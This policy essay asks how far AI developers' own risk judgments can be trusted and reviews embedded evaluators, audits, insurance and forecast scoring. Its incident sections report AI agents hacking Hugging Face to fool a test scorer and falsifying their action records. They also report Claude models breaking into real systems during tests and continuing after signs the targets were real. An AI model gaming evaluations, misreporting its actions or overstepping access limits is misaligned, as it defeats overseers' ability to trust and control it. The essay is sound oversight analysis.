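Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

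OpenAI points out that the warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. One of the outside investigators was also caught off guard, and titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An outsider asked in June might well have been as unconcerned as OpenAI's staff, but wouldn't have seen the alert.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. Companies publish system cards when they release new models, so their published assessments may contain little about the models that pose the greatest danger while still inside the company.

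### Two accounts of what the agents wanted

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

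OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July, a day after it linked the attack to its agents, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had reached the answers legitimately, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

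The agents were trying to cheat under either explanation, but METR's is more worrying for anyone who supervises AI agents by reading records of what they did. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying those records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. A regulator who relied on OpenAI's first account wouldn't have known to worry about this.

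OpenAI's mistake in July is understandable because it had much less evidence then, but it had written that "all evidence suggests" the agents were fixed on finding a solution. In its longer August report, published the same day as METR's, OpenAI said that most of the agents already had the right answer and were trying to satisfy the scorer, though it still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack. METR's work partly informed OpenAI's report, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other.

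METR also couldn't check OpenAI's account of its own mistakes. The scope OpenAI set for METR's study didn't include the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the affair. Outsiders therefore know about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI. Its account is unflattering, but Forlini notes that it omits the exact instructions researchers gave the agents.

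### Anthropic's late discoveries

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that built the tests.

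Anthropic had therefore been wrong for months about whether its tests were contained, even though the evidence was in its own transcripts. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

The review of 141,006 test runs turned out to be incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its search had missed, including transcripts of a fourth incident, from January. After finding it, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The company disclosed the fourth incident in September, as KSL reported in *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

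Anthropic and METR both judged the risks of Opus 4.6 to be very low that winter. Neither knew then that an early version of the model had broken into real systems in the January incident. This shows that a reviewer can agree with a developer because both are missing the same fact. Their conclusion may still be right, since the early version was running without its usual safeguards and caused no catastrophe.

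Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. It noted that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real, and saw this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

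In September Anthropic reported the results of those tests. Researchers restarted the newest model from various points in the transcript, and in most of the reruns it kept attacking, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. They also edited the transcript of Mythos 5, another of the models, to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

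Anthropic's first estimate was therefore too reassuring, and the company corrected it publicly. This looks more like sincere optimism than concealment. The correction isn't conclusive evidence of sincerity, though, because METR was about to receive the transcripts and might have reached the less flattering conclusion first.

Some outside evidence supports the later interpretation. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that incident.

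Anthropic's usual checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour and described them in system cards, so it had some idea of what might go wrong but had underestimated how bad it could be.

### Judgments about dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's rating of its Astra models is the clearest case of a developer and an outside tester agreeing. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its ability to break into well-protected systems. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, and said this supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

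The network was hardened, with no planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded against it, so the test was hard enough to tell the models apart. The test didn't fully match OpenAI's definition, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The institute tested the models' capabilities with their safeguards switched off, so its results don't show how well OpenAI judged the risk of releasing them with safeguards on. A company also has less reason to understate a model's capabilities than the chance that its safeguards will fail.

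In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that aren't novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

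A commentator who agrees with a developer's assessment hasn't independently tested the model. Nobody can safely test directly whether a model would help someone make a new weapon, so developers have to use safer tasks as substitutes. A score just below the threshold on those tasks gives some warning if models improve gradually, but if ability jumps, one model may be well below the threshold and the next well above it.

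Substitute tasks can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Someone who judged those models only by their answers to written questions might have expected a larger effect. The result is weak evidence about Mythos 5.2, which is more than a year newer, or about experts trying to make something novel.

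### Do the errors lean one way?

| Case | Developer's judgment | Outside finding or later evidence | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, scheming | Unable to cause severe harm | Barrett and colleagues: not established | Estimate; some evidence unpublished |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage | Very low risk | METR: agrees, but parts of the argument are weak | Strength of the evidence |
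| Opus 4.6, automated research | Very low risk | METR: agrees, but because of other evidence | Strength of the evidence; one miscounted answer |
| Anthropic's July 2026 models, automated research | Low risk | METR: agrees, but models may have crossed the early-warning threshold | Estimate of capability |
| OpenAI's security tests | Safe to continue | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Probably estimate; internal reporting |
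| Motive for the attack | Finding test solutions | METR: mainly fooling the scorer | Early evidence incomplete |
| Anthropic's security tests | Models were offline | Four incidents, discovered months later | Evidence not examined |
| Meaning of Anthropic's incidents | Closer to an operational failure | Anthropic, two months later: misaligned behaviour | Estimate |
| Astra, cybersecurity | "Critical" capability | UK AI Security Institute: supports the rating | None |
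| Mythos 5.2, biology | Below the higher threshold | No outside test; Mowshowitz agrees but doubts such tests | None so far |

In every row where the developer's assessment clearly differs from the later or outside one, the developer's was more reassuring. The only error in the other direction is the flawed experiment that exaggerated Opus 4.6's abilities. However, METR agreed with Anthropic each time on the overall level of catastrophic risk.

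The errors are mostly about whether a company controlled its own agents and understood their behaviour. No case is clearly explained by a company accepting more risk than outsiders would, although OpenAI's June decision might be. There is also little evidence of outright concealment, at least outside the allegations in California's lawsuit.

But underestimates of risk are much easier to notice than overestimates. If a company wrongly thinks a test is safe, somebody may get hacked, whereas if it cancels a test it wrongly thinks is dangerous, nothing happens to prompt an investigation. Suppose a company underestimates risk ten times and overestimates it ten times. If half of the underestimates and a tenth of the overestimates come to light, outsiders will see five underestimates and one overestimate, even though the company has no bias.

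Reviewers add to this effect because they look for weaknesses in claims that a model is safe. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Gemini wasn't safe to deploy, in order to counteract the developer's confirmation bias. Nobody has commissioned a similar review to find out whether a company was too cautious.

Other pressures make developers look better than they are. They choose who reviews them and what the reviewers see, and a company that expected an embarrassing result might not invite anyone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in an argument but not an incident that the company has overlooked. METR says that, while writing about Hugging Face, it was aware that its report might discourage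 companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though METR stands by its conclusions.

These cases are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic appears most often partly because it publishes risk reports and lets METR criticise them. The ten rows also aren't independent, since four concern the security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic or their aftermath, and three others rest on METR's judgment.

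None of the cases tests a forecast of catastrophe. A short run of releases without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is "very low", just as the shuttle's first 24 safe flights were weak evidence for the NASA managers' estimate.

Developers' known errors tend to be optimistic. The two sets of security tests are the strongest evidence of this, because the companies acted on beliefs that events then contradicted. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that developers' knowledge of their own models makes their judgment reliable, but not to estimate how much developers typically underestimate risk, or to say that a randomly chosen developer's estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

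## Using developers' evidence without relying on their judgment

An authority can use a developer's facts without accepting its conclusions. Developers now produce most of the evidence about their models, estimate the risk, set the threshold and report the result, but someone else could do any of these jobs. If a developer is sincerely too optimistic, having an outsider make the estimate helps most. If it conceals what it knows, outsiders need their own access to the evidence. Either change may lose some of the developer's knowledge.

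### Publishing the evidence

Outsiders can't check a claim that a risk is "low" if they don't know what it rests on. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verifying AI companies' claims about losing control of their models, because the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should behave more like scientists, looking for evidence on the questions that matter most and publishing as much of it as possible so that readers can form their own estimates.

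Cotra expects rival companies to benefit from more detailed public reports. Companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share details in private, so they learn from each other's public reports, which seldom include enough detail to help much. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed than company staff do, could also join the debate. Readers could judge the evaluators too. If an evaluator published only a verdict, readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator had been careless or too friendly to the company.

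Publishing the evidence and assumptions behind a risk judgment is a good remedy for sincere optimism. Suppose a company's testers get past a model's safeguards in 30 of 200 attempts, and the company calls the risk low because it expects real attackers to be less skilled. If it publishes both the test results and the assumption, a reader can accept the results and reject the assumption. Publication is less effective against concealment if the company chooses what to publish.

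Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies will want to protect their trade secrets. In the Hugging Face report, METR described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code. Anthropic redacted much more than that from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, published about six weeks after Cotra's essay. METR could at least say that material had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers had to rely on METR's judgment, which is what Cotra had hoped to avoid.

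Redactions mattered less earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Evidence about the pace of research is probably worth more to competitors than evidence about misbehaving agents.

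Even a heavily redacted review can help the public check a company's own reporting. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. The public statement wasn't false, but it made the company sound more certain than it was.

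### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evidence shouldn't be public, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack. Anthropic gives this as one reason for letting outsiders work inside the company instead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

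METR's assessment of Anthropic's research shows what such a team can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. METR used the facts Anthropic supplied to make its own estimate, which was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised the team.

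OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but says the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

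Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of the four. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

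Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an experimental model it never meant to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, the full findings would go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could never have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's own pilot at OpenAI, which covers training and internal use and will put six people inside the company for four months.

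Embedded evaluators protect against concealment better than published reports do, because they can find things the company wouldn't have volunteered, but they still have to know what to ask for. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which should help, since a regulator can treat a refusal as a sign of bad news.

It is less clear how well these evaluators guard against sincere optimism. They make their own estimates, but they will spend weeks or months among the company's staff and may come to share their views. The law students in Spamann's study came to favour a side within about an hour of joining it. The evaluators may also miss what employees know but have never written down, although interviews can recover some of it.

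### Proposals for full audits

In January 2026, before these arrangements began, about 45 researchers made a more ambitious proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders with deep access to check developers' claims about safety and security and to compare their practices with relevant standards. The contributors include Weil, Ramakrishnan and Ball, who disagree about liability and regulation, though contributors did not have to endorse every claim. Others work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect more work if the proposal were adopted.

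Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches best practice at the time they wrote. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet conduct an audit at either of the top two levels, so by the proposal's account auditors can't currently rule out strategic concealment.

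An audit of the whole organisation might catch problems that testing a model would not reveal, such as the poor internal reporting at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. For example, a conclusion that agents can't reach the internet would expire when an outside contractor changed the test environment.

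The proposal partly conflicts with Cotra's view that nobody knows enough about losing control of AI to write a standard for auditors to apply. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, because many details are rightly confidential and need experts to interpret them. The two approaches suit different questions. An auditor can establish whether a company's monitoring covers all its agents, as promised. Whether the monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it is still a research problem, and a certificate that seemed to settle it could do harm.

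Outside researchers also need legal protection. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators as part of an approach they called "trust but verify". Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, provided auditors follow established good practice.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

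Evaluators can become too close to a company, just as regulators can. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

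METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning several times, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't control it. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access and computing. A subtler threat to its independence is that it can do this work only if companies keep inviting it.

The best evidence on whether such dependence matters comes from a field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system worked badly, even though auditors could work at the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for dishonesty. Factories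 could buy an audit report for $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees (roughly $900), almost twice what the other plants reported paying. Independent engineers visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

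Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Pollution at the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

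Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor. The regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. Owners would have worried much less about a truthful report if the regulator couldn't act on it.

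The table compares the new system with two of the AI arrangements.

| Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor assigned at random | Chosen by Anthropic | Chosen by OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
| Flat fee from a central pool | No payment from Anthropic, but free computing | No payment from OpenAI, but free computing and workspace |
| Engineers repeat 20 percent of readings | No such checks announced | No such checks announced |
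| Higher pay for accuracy | None | None |
| Regulator can punish a bad result | No penalty attached | No penalty attached |

The AI evaluators have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, since the companies they assess don't pay them, but their arrangements lack nearly all the other changes made in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues would add some of these. They want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

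Copying the whole Gujarat system would mainly reduce concealment. Its auditors knew, or could easily have found out, that the readings they reported were wrong. But the agents in the company-valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues believed their biased figures, and a flat fee with a bonus for accuracy didn't correct the bias. Random assignment might reduce sincere bias too, by weakening an evaluator's attachment to one company, but an evaluator new to a company would take longer to understand its systems.

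The repeat measurements raise a harder problem, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly. An engineer can go back to the same chimney ten days later, and a second team can rerun a random fifth of the attacks on a model's safeguards. The Gujarat method can therefore make the evidence more reliable, but it can't show whether an evaluator has drawn the right estimate from it.

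### Setting the threshold outside the company

Under the current agreements, a company can release a model even if an embedded evaluator concludes that it has a 20 percent chance of causing serious harm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including measurement standards and a duty to fix what the testers find.

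Rubio-Licht describes two possible routes. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require the leading developers to accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body to test models before release, based on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. If the companies controlled that body, they would still be setting the threshold jointly.

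Moving only the threshold does not address sincere optimism or concealment. It might make both worse, because a firm limit tempts staff to lower their estimates instead.

A regulator could avoid this by basing the limit on evidence instead of estimates. It might forbid a release if independent testers get past the safeguards in more than five of 200 attempts. The company whose safeguards were beaten 30 times could not release its model, however confident it was that real attackers would succeed less often. The two-stage release proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs either, because the regulator caps the number of test users. Unlike a damages multiplier, neither rule requires anyone to know how optimistic the company is.

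But a rule like this ignores a lot of private knowledge. The developer may know that 25 of the 30 successful attacks produced nothing a criminal could use, or that a model which passed the test has a weakness the testers didn't try. Companies would also learn to build models that pass the test.

### Insurers as estimators

An insurer loses money if it sets a premium too low, so it has a financial reason not to underestimate risk. Trout notes that insurers can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, insist on safeguards, or refuse to insure them. But insurance also makes customers less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout finds mixed evidence on when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this carelessness. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply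 only superficially and hide information.

If several insurers compete, the developer will tend to choose the cheapest quote, which usually comes from the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk. That estimate will tend to be too low even if the insurers are unbiased on average, just as the most optimistic of several competing developers will tend to underestimate the risk. This is one argument for the single specialised insurer that Trout favours, which would insure a few major developers against catastrophes only.

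Trout would ideally make the insurer a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want them to be careful. Developers know enough to ask each other awkward questions, so a mutual might use private knowledge better than an outside insurer could. It would help less if its members were all too optimistic in the same way. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. With a captive, the developer would again be estimating its own risk.

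The main objection is that nobody knows how to price insurance against a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout answers it partly with case studies of how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. These cases show that insurers do sell cover against rare disasters, but because the disasters are rare, a wrong price can go unnoticed for a long time.

Suppose an insurer covers four developers for $10 billion each and thinks each has a 1 percent chance of a claim every year. Ignoring its costs, it charges each of them $100 million a year. If the true chance is 4 percent, it should charge each $400 million. Even at 4 percent, there is about a 20 percent chance that none of the four will make a claim in ten years. The insurer would then have collected $4 billion in premiums and would appear to have judged the risk well.

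Insurers also estimate what they will have to pay, which can be much less than the harm. In this example, an insurer would count a $1 trillion disaster as $10 billion, and would count one that nobody can trace to the developer as nothing.

An insurer can correct a developer's sincere but overly optimistic estimate of risk if it isn't equally optimistic itself. It can also limit concealment by demanding evidence before it sells a policy and refusing to pay if the developer broke the terms. But it would normally keep that evidence private. The public would see at most the premium, and might not be able to tell whether a low one reflected a safe company, a low coverage limit or a mistake.

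### Scoring developers' forecasts

A regulator could also let developers keep estimating risks and measure how accurate they are. Before each release, the developer would give probabilities for events that outsiders could check within a few months. Examples are whether anyone will publish a reliable way around the safeguards within 30 days, and whether an agent will enter an outside computer without permission in its first 100,000 tasks. The regulator would choose the questions, so that the company couldn't pick easy ones, and someone outside the company would decide whether each event had happened. The developer's answers would be far more informative than the broad categories in Anthropic's staff survey about automated research.

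Suppose a developer gives 100 events a 5 percent chance each, and 15 of them happen. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, the chance of 15 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000. The regulator could reasonably read the developer's next 5 percent as 15 percent. With 20 forecasts and three events, the proportion is the same, but three or more would happen by luck about 8 percent of the time, so the method needs a lot of forecasts.

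This kind of recalibration works well when a developer's optimism is sincere and stable. It also uses more of the developer's private knowledge than the other arrangements do, because the corrected estimates still reflect the developer's ability to tell risky models from safe ones. If the developer is more optimistic about its flagship products, the regulator would need a separate record for them, and there may be too few flagship products to provide one.

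The method is weaker against concealment. In theory, the Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. A developer that believes an event has a 20 percent chance can expect a score of 0.16 if it says so and 0.1825 if it says 5 percent. But a company won't care about a difference of 0.0225 if saying 5 percent gets a billion-dollar product approved. It might care more about its reputation, since a regulator that caught it understating risks would adjust all its later estimates upward.

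Using the forecasts to make decisions also makes their accuracy harder to check. If the regulator blocks every model with a high forecast, nobody finds out whether those forecasts were right. The regulator would have to allow limited trials of some of those models to find out.

Scores help very little with unprecedented harm. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per release when it is really 1 in 1,000. After 200 releases, the chance that nothing has happened is 98 percent if the company is right and 82 percent if it is wrong, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that its estimate is right. The company's record on ordinary events might not help either, because people can be well calibrated about common failures and badly wrong about rare ones.

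A regulator could break a catastrophe into steps that happen often enough to score a company's forecasts of each one. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of escaping from a test, the company fails to notice 10 percent of incidents within a day, and 10 percent of incidents reach an important system. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. But a model clever enough to escape is probably better at hiding and at breaking into other systems. If each of the later steps has a 50 percent chance once a model has escaped, the overall chance rises to 2.5 percent. A company that forecasts each step accurately could still underestimate the chance of all three by a factor of 25.
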